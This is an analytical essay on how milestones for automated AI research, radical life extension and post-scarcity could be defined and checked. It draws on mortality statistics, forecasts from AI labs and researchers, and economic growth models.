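OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The deadline is precise, but "intern" and "researcher" don't specify a level of performance. In October OpenAI's agents still completed fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and managers would disagree about whether that matches an intern's performance. Outsiders could have judged the claim if OpenAI had stated a target success rate on a fixed set of tasks and published the results.

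OpenAI also tracks AI self-improvement as a risk category in its Preparedness Framework. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches the next level, Critical, if it is an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or if it produces an improvement as large as a new model generation in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and sustains this pace for several months.

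According to therandomarchivist's personal blog, *2027*, OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra High. The High level depends on judging how good an imaginary assistant would be, so two careful assessors could easily disagree.

The speed test for Critical is much better specified, because it includes a ratio, a baseline year and a duration. The drawback is that it requires several months of evidence. If "several" means four, a company moving at five times its 2024 pace would make 20 months of progress at the 2024 rate before it could confirm that the model had reached the threshold.

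### Patel and Erdil

Patel's forecast also changed considerably in 2026. Earlier in the year, Patel expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer. On 13 November, as Buntz reports in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*, Patel said that AI as good as the best humans at AI research was a couple of years away, and possibly only months. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* also quotes Patel as predicting that AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

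METR's report can't have caused all of this change. In an interview quoted in HotAir's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026), Patel had already said in mid-October that systems matching people in every cognitive domain were a couple of years away. AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

In the same interview, Patel described an Anthropic employee who expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months, or by about July 2027, but wouldn't say why. The employee may well have had good evidence, and Yudkowsky argued that people at the leading project see a breakthrough coming before anyone else can. But outsiders can't judge that evidence beforehand and can only check whether the forecast was right once the date arrives.

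Ege Erdil, a co-author of the chess estimate of r, is much less convinced that AI will advance so quickly. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

The end of 2028 will therefore be a useful test, but probably not a decisive one. Suppose you put equal trust in Erdil and a more bullish forecaster, who gives a 65 per cent chance of such an AI by then. If it hasn't arrived, your trust in the bullish forecaster should fall from 50 per cent to about 30. If it has, your trust should rise to about 76 per cent, but too late to serve as a warning. To learn more before then, forecasters would need to disagree about smaller events with earlier dates, such as the success rate of OpenAI's agents next summer.

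### What AI researchers said would change their minds

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested asking AI researchers what their personal fire alarm would be. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) did something similar in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25: seven who worked at frontier companies, four who had previously worked at one, nine academics, and five from nonprofits and the rest of the industry.

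Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed more about how it would happen. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path through steady improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Each group has reasons to lean its own way. Companies need to impress investors, and one academic said that raising the subject could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

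These figures don't show how common each view is among AI researchers, because the sample was not random and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to accept the invitation. The interviews also took place before most of the evidence from 2026 existed.

Milestones came up in 22 of the interviews. The most common kind, mentioned eight times, was coding ability, such as writing 10,000 lines without an error. Other interviewees wanted to see AI discover a new algorithm or train a model unaided, or make researchers ten times as productive. AI's results in mathematics and computer science in the autumn of 2026 have probably met the new-algorithm milestone. Tenfold productivity is harder to confirm, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

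The researchers were divided on whether governments should set red lines, meaning limits that would trigger a strong response if AI crossed them. One forecaster described the main difficulty: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A benchmark score is easy to check, but AI could reach it without setting off an intelligence explosion. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better, but people would argue over whether it had happened. Several participants preferred to make companies report how much of their research AI was doing, which would at least give outsiders the data to apply their own thresholds.

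Even a concrete milestone can become impossible to check. One frontier researcher proposed watching for a time horizon of 40 hours, about a working week, and guessed that it might take another five doublings to get there. METR's current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so METR couldn't use them to confirm that an AI had passed the milestone.

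## Radical life extension as a milestone

Longer life is the first benefit that some writers expect from an intelligence explosion. It should be easier to measure than AI capability, because years are an agreed unit and governments have counted deaths for more than a century. But the results take a long time to appear. According to *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, the oldest verified person, Jeanne Calment, lived to 122. Even someone aged 122 today couldn't turn 150 before 2054.

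### Three possible criteria

The most literal criterion is a higher maximum lifespan, which requires someone to outlive Calment. In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad bet the demographer Jay Olshansky that the first person to reach 150 was already alive. The bet has clear terms but could stay open until 2150. A record also depends on one exceptional person. If everyone under 60 received a treatment tomorrow that added twenty healthy years, the record might not change for more than 60 years. Biologists still dispute whether lifespan has a fixed limit, though Steele (2026) reports in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)* that many estimates put it at around 150.

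A fast rise in average life expectancy would show up much sooner. According to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, a 2024 paper in *Nature Aging* by Olshansky and colleagues set the threshold for radical life extension at a gain of 0.3 years in life expectancy per calendar year. Some demographers had expected that pace to continue after 2000. It is a low bar for "radical", since a country with a life expectancy of 80 would need a century at that pace to reach 110.

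Longevity escape velocity, a far more demanding milestone, is the point at which life expectancy rises by at least one year each calendar year. Someone who could expect 30 more years in 2040 could still expect at least 30 in 2041. The theorist Aubrey de Grey described the idea in 2004 and compared it to jumping off a cliff with a jet pack strong enough to carry the jumper upwards rather than only delay the landing.

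### What the mortality data showed

Olshansky and colleagues examined deaths between 1990 and 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and eight countries with very high life expectancy. Gains in life expectancy had slowed markedly since 1990. Hong Kong and South Korea did somewhat better than the rest, while American life expectancy had almost stopped rising even before the pandemic.

They also estimated that, at current death rates, an average of 5.1 per cent of women and 1.8 per cent of men born recently will reach 100. Hong Kong had the highest figures, at 12.8 and 4.4 per cent. A German summary in sportärztezeitung gives the paper's ceiling for this century as 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men, unless medicine can slow ageing itself.

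Each further year of life expectancy is hard to gain. Raising it from 82 to 83 for men would take a 9.5 per cent cut in death rates from all causes, and raising it from 88 to 89 for women would take a 20.3 per cent cut. A life expectancy of 110 would require curing or eliminating most of today's major causes of death.

### The speed needed for escape velocity

An adult's yearly risk of death doubles about every eight years of age. Medical progress pushes the other way by lowering the risk at each age over time. A simple formula combines the two:

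m(x, t) = m₀ · e^(bx − ct)

- m is the death rate at age x in calendar year t, and m₀ is a constant.
- b sets how fast the death rate rises with age. Doubling every eight years makes b equal to ln 2 / 8, or about 0.087.
- c sets how fast progress lowers the death rate at every age.

People get one year older every calendar year, so x and t rise together. After s years, a person's risk of death has been multiplied by e^((b − c)s). If c is smaller than b, the risk keeps climbing and remaining life expectancy shrinks. If c equals b, ageing and progress cancel out, so the risk and remaining life expectancy stay constant. Escape velocity therefore requires death rates at every age to fall by about 8.3 per cent each year (1 − e^(−0.087)).

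American data roughly confirm the value of b. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) gives a 2025 death rate of 381 per 100,000 at ages 45–54 and 4,087 at ages 75–84. The rate therefore rises nearly 11-fold over 30 years of age, doubling every 8.8 years, which would lower the required fall to 7.6 per cent. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) puts the required fall at about 10 per cent, because risk rises more steeply at the ages when most people die.

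If a 60-year-old has a 0.84 per cent yearly risk of death, then without medical progress that risk doubles four times by age 92, to about 13 per cent. At escape velocity it stays at 0.84 per cent, and the person would live another 119 years on average. With a constant yearly risk, everyone would still die eventually.

The formula also relates escape velocity to the 0.3-year threshold. Cutting every death rate by 8.3 per cent gives people the risks of someone a year younger, which adds about one year to life expectancy. A gain of 0.3 years therefore takes a fall of about 2.6 per cent. Olshansky and colleagues calculated 9.5 per cent for men, which is close to the formula's 8.3 per cent, but 20.3 per cent for women, which is more than twice as high. The formula may therefore understate the reductions needed for further gains in populations that already live very long.

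### Comparison with official statistics

The US Social Security trustees have to forecast deaths to know how long they will be paying pensions. Their *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) gives the rates of decline in the first four rows below, and the last two come from the formula.

| Death rates | Average fall per year |
|---|---|
| All ages, 1979–2024 | 0.82% |
| Ages 65 and over, 1900–2024 | 0.77% |
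| All ages, central projection for 2025–2100 | 0.73% |
| All ages, fastest projection for 2025–2100 | 1.28% |
| Needed for 0.3 extra years of life expectancy per year | 2.6% |
| Needed for escape velocity | 8.3% |

Progress since 1979 has been about a tenth as fast as escape velocity requires. Even the fastest projection is half of what the lower threshold requires.

American life expectancy rose from 78.4 to 79 years in 2024, according to CDC's *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline* (2026). That is twice the 0.3-year threshold for radical life extension, but it is not a sign of slower ageing. Scientific American reports that deaths from unintentional injuries, a category that includes most overdoses, fell the most, accounting for nearly a third of the drop in the overall death rate. Recovery from an overdose epidemic is a one-off gain, so a fair test of the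 threshold needs an average over a decade or so.

The provisional figures for 2025 contain a false alarm. The death rate among Americans aged 85 and over fell by 7.6 per cent in a single year, which is almost escape velocity, but the number of deaths in that age group rose from about 890,000 to 900,000. The rate could fall only because the estimated population grew, and dividing deaths by the death rate implies an implausible 9 per cent growth in one year. Ahmad and colleagues warn that the population estimates for the two years used different methods, and this probably explains much of the apparent improvement. At ages 65–74, the death rate fell by only 1.7 per cent.

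### Why confirmation takes decades

News reports give period life expectancy, which is how long people would live on average if this year's death rates at every age never changed. Cohort life expectancy is how long people born in a given year actually live on average, and nobody knows it for certain until they have all died. Escape velocity is a claim about cohort life expectancy, because it depends on how death rates will change during the rest of people's lives.

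Period data can still show how fast death rates are falling now, but not whether the fall will continue. The American government published provisional figures for 2025 in July 2026, so a sudden fall of 8 per cent a year would be visible within months.

Suppose a new drug halves the risk of death at every age and takes eight years to reach everyone. During those eight years, death rates would fall by about 8.3 per cent a year and life expectancy would rise by about one year per year, so the statistics would look exactly like escape velocity. Then the improvement would stop, and people would have gained eight years of life rather than centuries. Anthropic's capability scores posed the same problem, because a single jump could resemble a lasting change of pace, but there it took months to tell the two apart.

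### The optimists' case

De Grey argues that researchers could cure ageing in stages. He divides ageing into seven kinds of accumulated damage and proposes therapies to repair each. If the first therapies add 30 per cent to healthy life, their users gain about 20 years, during which researchers can develop better ones. Small differences in birth date would then lead to large differences in lifespan. De Grey calculates that if death rates fell by 10 per cent a year indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

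The argument is valid if each new generation of therapies arrives in time, but whether they would is disputed. Even on de Grey's account, people who received the first therapies late in life would gain only 20 or 30 years.

AI could speed up research enough to reach longevity escape velocity, which the futurist Ray Kurzweil expects by the early 2030s. *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a more detailed case for faster progress. Amodei, a former biologist, thinks more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or editing living things. A small number of people make these discoveries, and they often could have made them years earlier, which suggests that a shortage of talent limits progress. AI systems able to do everything biologists do might therefore speed up progress tenfold,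 delivering 50 to 100 years of it in five to ten. Amodei doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

Amodei then applies this to lifespan. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* quotes his argument that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so another doubling to 150 would be "on trend" for a compressed twenty-first. He adds that people might reach escape velocity once they live to 150, though biology may not allow it. In January 2025 he told an audience at Davos that a doubling might take as little as five to ten years, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* (2025).

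The compressed century is a serious argument about research, but the extrapolation to a lifespan of 150 is weak. Much of the twentieth-century gain in life expectancy came from preventing child deaths, as Amodei acknowledges. American death rates under age 15 have fallen by 2.83 per cent a year since 1900, nearly four times as fast as those over 65. Few early deaths are left to prevent, since only about 6.5 per cent of the Americans who died in 2025 were under 45.

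By contrast, if death rates kept falling at the recent 0.82 per cent a year, a century of progress would add about nine and a half years to life expectancy. If AI compressed that century into ten years, death rates would fall at almost exactly the speed needed for escape velocity, but American life expectancy after those ten years would be about 88.

Medicine also couldn't plausibly get people to 150 by treating one disease after another. By the same formula, adding 75 years would require cutting the risk of death at every age more than 600-fold. Slowing ageing would be far more effective. If, from birth, the risk of death doubled every sixteen years instead of every eight, life expectancy would rise from 79 to about 140.

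### The demographers' reply

In 1990 Olshansky and his colleagues correctly predicted that gains in life expectancy would slow early in the twenty-first century (TIME, 2024). His 2024 paper concludes that radical life extension is implausible this century unless medicine can slow biological ageing.

Many of the critics accept the paper's data but object to its title, which calls radical life extension implausible without mentioning that condition. De Grey agrees that lifespans won't rise by more than another decade without fundamental breakthroughs against ageing, but says the paper gives no reason to think such breakthroughs unlikely. In an interview for Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024), Harvard biologist William Mair points out that nobody used any treatment designed to slow ageing during the years the paper covers. The paper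 itself states that its limits "are not brick walls".

So the two sides largely agree about what would happen without a treatment for ageing. Past mortality data can't show whether AI will help to find one, but they rule out the idea that radical life extension is already under way and only needs to speed up a little.

### Biological clocks and an AI-designed drug

Because deaths take so long to observe, researchers look for substitute outcomes that change sooner. The most popular are ageing clocks, models that estimate a person's biological age from measurements of the body. Proteomic clocks use the levels of hundreds or thousands of proteins in the blood.

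The best-known result of 2026 comes from rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to pick the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. In a trial in China, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less, according to The Rundown AI's *Insilico’s AI-designed drug shows an early aging signal in lung disease patients* (2026).

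In September 2026, Insilico and its academic partners published an analysis of blood from 42 of the patients. They measured 2,841 proteins and applied six aging clocks that different teams had built (Garth, 2026, *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test*). All six pointed towards a younger biological age. After four weeks at 60 milligrams a day, four of the clocks showed reductions of 2.7 to 3.5 years.

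The agreement between the six clocks is limited evidence that the drug slows ageing. LTBP2, a protein associated with fibrosis, influences all six, so they could all be reflecting healthier lungs. Only 21 of the 54 comparisons met the study's statistical threshold, and the evidence was weaker by week 12. The dose with the broadest agreement between clocks was also not the one that helped the lungs most. Nobody has yet tested whether the drug has the same effect in healthy people, which would be the most direct way to distinguish slower ageing from treated lung disease.

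Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, is more cautious than many outsiders. He told Negrin Ochoa (2026), in *Insilico’s Co-CEO Has Big Hopes*, that proving an effect on ageing would take a decade, and he called the idea that AI has brought us close to doubling lifespans "absolute nonsense".

### What would validate a clock

An age clock can predict death without being a good test of treatments. Grey hair also predicts a higher risk of death, but dyeing it doesn't help anyone live longer. *Associations of proteomic age clocks with lifestyle risk factors* (Robinson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared clocks with later disease and deaths in two European populations. Studies like this are necessary, but they test only how well clocks predict outcomes.

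Validating an ageing clock would require trials that test several treatments and record both clock readings and deaths. If the treatments that lower clock readings most also reduce deaths most, researchers could start to trust the clock for similar drugs. One successful drug wouldn't be enough, because it might change the clock and save lives through separate mechanisms. Until such trials exist, researchers can't convert a three-year fall on a clock into years of life gained.

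In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants regulators to develop standards for accepting substitute measures of this kind, especially for ageing. This would speed up approval if the substitutes were good, but relying on a misleading ageing clock would speed up the approval of drugs that don't work.

### Animal tests

Animal lifespan studies provide direct evidence about survival, and they are quick to run in short-lived species. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* notes that silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's life. But de Grey himself argued that restricting food, the best-known way to extend animal lives, would lengthen the lives of long-lived species by a much smaller proportion. Results in dogs or monkeys would therefore be more persuasive than results in worms, though they take longer.

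In 2004, de Grey proposed an unusually good milestone. Researchers would take mice from a long-lived strain, start treatment when they had lived two thirds of their normal span, and triple the time they had left. If the strain normally lives three years, mice treated at two would have to survive until five. The criterion specifies the animal, the starting age and the size of the effect, and an experiment could meet it in three years. De Grey gave a high probability of success within ten years, given funding of perhaps $100 million a year. No one had produced such mice by 2014, but because the forecast depended on funding, this is weak evidence about whether his approach could work.

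### Trials in older people

Mair says that researchers can't run a study covering whole human lifetimes. But they could learn a lot from trials in older people, whose death rates are high enough to produce results within a few years. How large such a trial must be depends heavily on how well the drug works.

About 4.1 per cent of Americans aged 75–84 die each year. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drug's effect at the usual standard of statistical significance, a trial of a drug that halved the risk of death would need only about 65 deaths across both halves of the trial. That many deaths could be expected among some 2,200 people in a single year. If the drug cut the risk by 8.3 per cent, equivalent to making people one year younger, the trial would need about 4,200 deaths, which would mean following 29,000 people for four years. Volunteers are usually healthier than average,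 so real trials would have to be larger or longer.

This supports Amodei's view that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. A spectacular treatment could prove itself quickly.

A drug that slowed ageing could easily be harder to recognise than one that halved the risk of death at every age, even though it would be more valuable. If it halved the pace of ageing from the day an 80-year-old started taking it, the risk of death would begin at the normal level and rise more slowly. After four years the risk would be only 16 per cent lower than normal, and it would average about 8 per cent lower over that time, so the trial would again need roughly 29,000 people. Over a whole life, however, halving the pace of ageing would add about 60 years, while halving the risk of death at every age would add only eight.

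### How much AI has sped up drug development

Insilico took about 18 months to go from choosing its target to naming a molecule ready for the last tests before human trials, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. The later stages have been much slower. The trial of 71 patients ended in June 2024, and the final-stage trial, with about 320 patients, began in July 2026. That trial will test whether the drug works against the lung disease, not whether it slows ageing.

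Amodei puts the typical time for a drug to pass through regulation at seven to eight years. If finding a candidate used to take four years and AI cuts that to 18 months, the whole process shrinks from about eleven and a half years to nine. AI would have to shorten trials, or make more drugs succeed, to have a much larger effect. By 2024 it hadn't clearly raised success rates. An analysis that year found that about 40 per cent of AI-discovered drugs succeeded in mid-stage trials, similar to the rate for other drugs. The sample was small, and today's models are far more capable than those that designed these drugs.

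Other work is at an earlier stage. In 2025 OpenAI and the start-up Retro Biosciences reported that an AI model had redesigned the Yamanaka factors, proteins that can turn adult cells back into stem cells. In the laboratory, the new versions raised markers of this change more than 50-fold, according to International Business Times' *Can AI Help Reverse Aging?*. In 2026 American regulators allowed Life Biosciences to begin the first human trial of a related treatment, ER-100, according to Primera Hora's *Inician primeros ensayos clínicos para revertir la edad en humanos* (2026). The trial aims to restore sight in people with damaged optic nerves. Success would show that partly resetting cells can repair one human tissue, which would be a major result but would provide little evidence about lifespan. As of September, no treatment had been proven to extend healthy human life.

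### Which version could be identified in advance

We can already write a precise criterion for each of the three versions of radical life extension, but not for an intelligence explosion. We can do little more than that for maximum lifespan, because a treatment given to people now in middle age could not affect the record for the longest human life for decades.

A fast rise in average life expectancy is the version of this milestone that is easiest to detect as it begins. A suitable criterion would be an average gain of at least 0.3 years per calendar year over ten years. It would require the same method of estimating population throughout, so that a revised census couldn't decide the result, and separate figures for people over 65, so that an overdose epidemic couldn't either.

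Statisticians could detect within a year or two that death rates were falling fast enough for escape velocity, but they could never confirm from the speed alone that this pace would last. They would have better evidence if successive falls came from different treatments, because a single breakthrough would then be a less likely explanation.

Nobody can forecast the date of any life-extension milestone with much confidence, because each depends on a treatment for ageing that doesn't yet exist. Large trials in older people would probably give the earliest trustworthy warning. If a drug that halved the risk of death entered such a trial in 2028, researchers could know by 2030 that it worked, years before enough people had taken it to change national life expectancy.

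## Post-scarcity as a milestone

Post-scarcity has no agreed unit of measurement, unlike life extension, which is measured in years. Writers also use the word for several conditions. Some mean that everyone has enough to live on, others that goods cost almost nothing or that nobody needs to work. They often use forecasts of explosive economic growth as a proxy for all three. A society could meet any one of these conditions without the others, so anyone who wants to test for post-scarcity has to choose a meaning first.

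### Enough for everyone, free goods or no work

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, John Maynard Keynes (1930) distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever others have, from relative needs, which they satisfy only by getting ahead of their neighbours. He thought relative needs might have no limit, but predicted that by 2030 living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high, and that the struggle to meet absolute needs might be over or nearly over. People would still want something to do, so they might share the remaining work by each working fifteen hours a week.

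Keynes's income forecast has been roughly right, but the fifteen-hour week he predicted never came. The economist Charles Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, puts American growth at roughly 2 per cent a year for the past 150 years, and 96 years at that rate multiply income by 6.7. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* argues that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s because the well-off took most of the productivity gains from then on. Alternatively, people may want more than Keynes expected. Either way, average income is a poor test of post-scarcity, because it rose about as much as Keynes predicted without bringing the age of leisure.

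In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) imagines a world in which human labour is obsolete. According to The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what's left*, Bostrom uses "post-scarcity" for a scenario in which technology does all economically valuable work at almost no cost, which combines free goods with the end of necessary work. Bostrom is mainly interested in a further stage, "post-instrumentality", in which people's efforts serve no practical purpose. In a review of the book, Hammerton (2024) distinguishes this stage from the post-work and post-scarcity societies of shallower utopias. No official statistic comes close to measuring post-instrumentality, but the other meanings are easier to measure.

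| Meaning | What could measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has enough | Household surveys of income and spending | Someone has to decide what "enough" includes |
| Goods cost almost nothing | Prices, expressed in hours of work | An average hides the goods that stay expensive |
| Nobody needs to work | Labour's share of the cost of goods | Owners of scarce land can also push this share down |
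| Explosive growth | Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces | Output can soar while many people stay poor |

### Why cheap thinking need not make everything cheap

Suppose a household spends $40,000 a year, half of it on things that AI makes free and half on things that AI can't make any cheaper, such as land and the company of a human carer. Its cost of living falls to $20,000, and further progress in AI can't reduce it. If the household keeps buying goods in the same proportions, it can buy at most twice as much as before.

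Even that may be optimistic, because the household's neighbours now have $20,000 to spare too. If they all try to move to the same few streets near the park, house prices will rise until the extra money is gone.

The same arithmetic gives a ceiling for any share of spending:

| Share of spending that AI makes free | Largest possible rise in living standards | Yearly growth if this takes 15 years |
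|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.5% |
| 50% | 2 times | 4.7% |
| 90% | 10 times | 16.6% |
| 98% | 50 times | 30% |

Growth of 30 per cent a year for 15 years would therefore require AI to make nearly everything free, including most of what seems hardest to automate. A short burst of such growth would be much easier to achieve. If the goods and services that make up half of all spending became free over 32 months, growth would also be about 30 per cent a year, but it would then fall back to the rate possible in the other half.

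People could get past these ceilings by switching to whatever has become cheap. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2015) tested whether they do, using American data on up to 90 categories of consumer spending since 1929. On the whole, the categories whose prices fell fastest took a slightly smaller share of spending over time. This pattern, known as the Baumol effect, has slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, but it means spending tends to drift towards the goods that technology improves least.

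Economists often apply this reasoning to whole industries. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) points out that manufacturing, law and banking make up about a fifth of the American and British economies, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by only 20 per cent. That figure assumes customers want twice as much from these industries. If they want the same mix of goods and services, and workers move to other industries to supply it, the gain is 11 per cent.

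Some goods would stay scarce however capable AI became. AI might design and build houses very cheaply, but it couldn't put more of them on the same beach. Status goods are scarce by definition, since they satisfy what Keynes called relative needs. In a blog post on Bostrom's book, Smith gives the example of places at Oxford or Harvard. Excellent AI tutors could teach everyone what Harvard teaches, but no more people could say they had studied there.

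Energy is a softer limit, because people can build more power stations and use power more efficiently. Nordhaus estimates that the electricity needed for a calculation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. Heating water or smelting aluminium offers no comparable savings, so cheap computing doesn't guarantee cheap energy for other uses.

### Jones's weak links

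Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". A desktop computer gives its owner about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can solve a huge set of equations almost instantly, while a person still has to decide which ones are worth solving. In an earlier version of the essay, Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, so the largest gains come late. AI research has the same kind of bottlenecks, but post-scarcity also depends on the tasks done on every farm, hospital and building site.

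Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate how much automation has contributed to American growth. For any given task, the productivity of machines has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of people, so productivity on a task grows faster once machines take it over. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) attributes about half of past growth to automation.

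Their forecasts vary widely with the assumed pace of AI. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes results in which output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) reports that growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040 in the fastest scenario, where every kind of machine improves as quickly as computer chips have. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to assume. Weak links are a good reason to expect delay, but they don't show how long it will last.

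### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus, who won a Nobel Prize in economics, asked what an observer should see in ordinary economic statistics if a "singularity" were approaching. His model has two inputs, labour (L) and information capital (K), meaning computers, software and the like. The quality of that capital, A, improves quickly:

Y = F(AK, L)

Y is output. People invest a fixed share of it in new capital, which slowly wears out. The growth rate of output, g(Y), is then:

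g(Y) = α · [g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α) · g(L)

Here α is capital's share of national income, and it changes according to how easily capital can replace labour. As in the debate over compute, economists measure this with an elasticity of substitution, σ:

- If σ is below 1, capital's share shrinks towards zero. Growth sinks to the growth rate of the workforce, and better computers eventually make no difference.
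- If σ is exactly 1, capital's share is constant and growth settles at a steady rate.
- If σ is above 1, capital's share rises towards 100 per cent. Output becomes proportional to AK, so information capital produces more information capital, and growth speeds up without limit.

The last case is surprising because, as Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* observes, innovation never speeds up. In Nordhaus's example, the workforce is constant, capital improves by 10 per cent a year and σ is 1.25. Economic growth passes 20 per cent a year, his threshold for a singularity, when capital's share of income reaches 80 per cent, and goes off the chart after about 70 years.

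Nordhaus (2017) drew six tests from the model and applied them to the United States.

| Sign of a singularity | Data | Result | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (σ above 1) | Earlier studies and recent data | Ambiguous: σ is close to 1 | None |
| Productivity growth rises | Productivity of labour and capital combined, 1890–2014 | Negative: growth peaked in the 1950s | None |
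| Capital takes a rising share of income | National income, 1948–2015 | Positive: up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | Private capital since 1960 | Negative: capital grew slightly slower than output | None |
| Information capital takes a rising share of all capital | Private assets, 1960–2012 | Positive, but the share is still small | More than 100 years away |
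| Productivity surges outside the computer industries | Productivity by industry up to 2014 | Negative | None |

The last test checks whether official figures miss gains from computing. Nordhaus reasoned that if they did, industries that use computers should show unexplained leaps in productivity. The 2015 version used a somewhat different list of tests, which covered demand for cheap goods, the price of capital, and wages, among other things. The price of capital relative to wages fell by 1.5 per cent a year in the 1990s but only 0.5 per cent a year from 2000 to 2012. Growth in real pay slowed too. Five of the seven tests in that version were negative.

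One of Nordhaus's arguments about unmeasured productivity gains contains an arithmetic error. He supposes that official figures understate productivity growth by 10 percentage points a year for the computing goods that consumers buy, which make up about 2.5 per cent of GDP. In the 2015 paper, he calculates that this would hide 0.025 percentage points of overall growth a year, but the correct figure is 0.25. That would be a quarter of measured productivity growth in 2000–14, which is significant but far too little to conceal a singularity.

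The dates are the weakest part of the exercise. Nordhaus got 2100 by extending a straight line from a capital share of roughly 40 per cent to one of 80 per cent. In his model, with σ at 1.25, that change requires effective capital per worker to rise nearly 8,000-fold. This takes about 64 years if effective capital grows by 15 per cent a year, but only 19 if it grows by 60 per cent. Much faster progress in AI could therefore bring the date forward by decades, and data from before 2015 would not show it. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* similarly complains that the tests use a small amount of fairly short-term data.

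### Stanford's update

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now runs a version of these tests every month. It keeps three of Nordhaus's six: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital. The lab dropped σ because nobody can estimate it both reliably and quickly, and unmeasured productivity for lack of regular data. It rejected the ratio of capital to output because it is unclear which way the ratio should move. The ratio might rise at first if companies pile up machines before output grows, but it would fall in a full explosion as each machine produced more and more.

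The lab added indicators such as interest rates and electricity generation, bringing the total to 12. On 1 July 2026 it rated two of them as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral. It saw no decisive evidence overall. In another version of the tracker, which Stanford Digital Economy Lab calls the Takeoff Tracker, interest rates count as neutral, so only three ratings are mild.

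Both strong ratings, for capital's share of income and for the share of software and research in business assets, are weaker than they sound. The lab compares each indicator with what would have been likely if it had stayed at its 2010 level, so a slow rise that began decades ago and never sped up can earn a "strong" rating. The lab chose this rule deliberately, because in Nordhaus's model a steady rise in capital's share is part of the path to a singularity. But such a rise isn't evidence that AI has changed anything. Output growth and both measures of productivity growth, where a recent break would matter most, were all rated neutral.

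### The case for 30 per cent growth

World output grows by about 3 per cent a year, so Tom Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, 30 per cent, is a tenfold acceleration. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu assessed twelve arguments for and against AI causing explosive growth. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that they gave it even odds of happening by the end of this century, with a lot of uncertainty. It also reports that many economic models predict explosive growth if AI lets capital replace labour.

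Adding machines brings diminishing returns when there aren't enough people to run them. If a country doubles its machines but not its workers, output might rise by about a third. If the machines need no people, doubling them doubles output. Raising and training a worker takes about twenty years, while a factory could build a robot in days. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) therefore predicts that accumulating computers and robots will become the main engine of growth. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that runaway growth is also possible in theory when data and capital reinforce each other, even though each alone produces only limited growth.

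But replacing workers isn't enough by itself. Suppose people invest a quarter of all output and 5 per cent of machines wear out each year. Output can then grow by 30 per cent a year only if machines produce 1.4 times their own cost each year, and so pay for themselves in under nine months. In today's rich countries, the capital stock is worth several years of output. A chip that does a lawyer's job might pay for itself that quickly, but a robot that builds houses would have to become far cheaper first.

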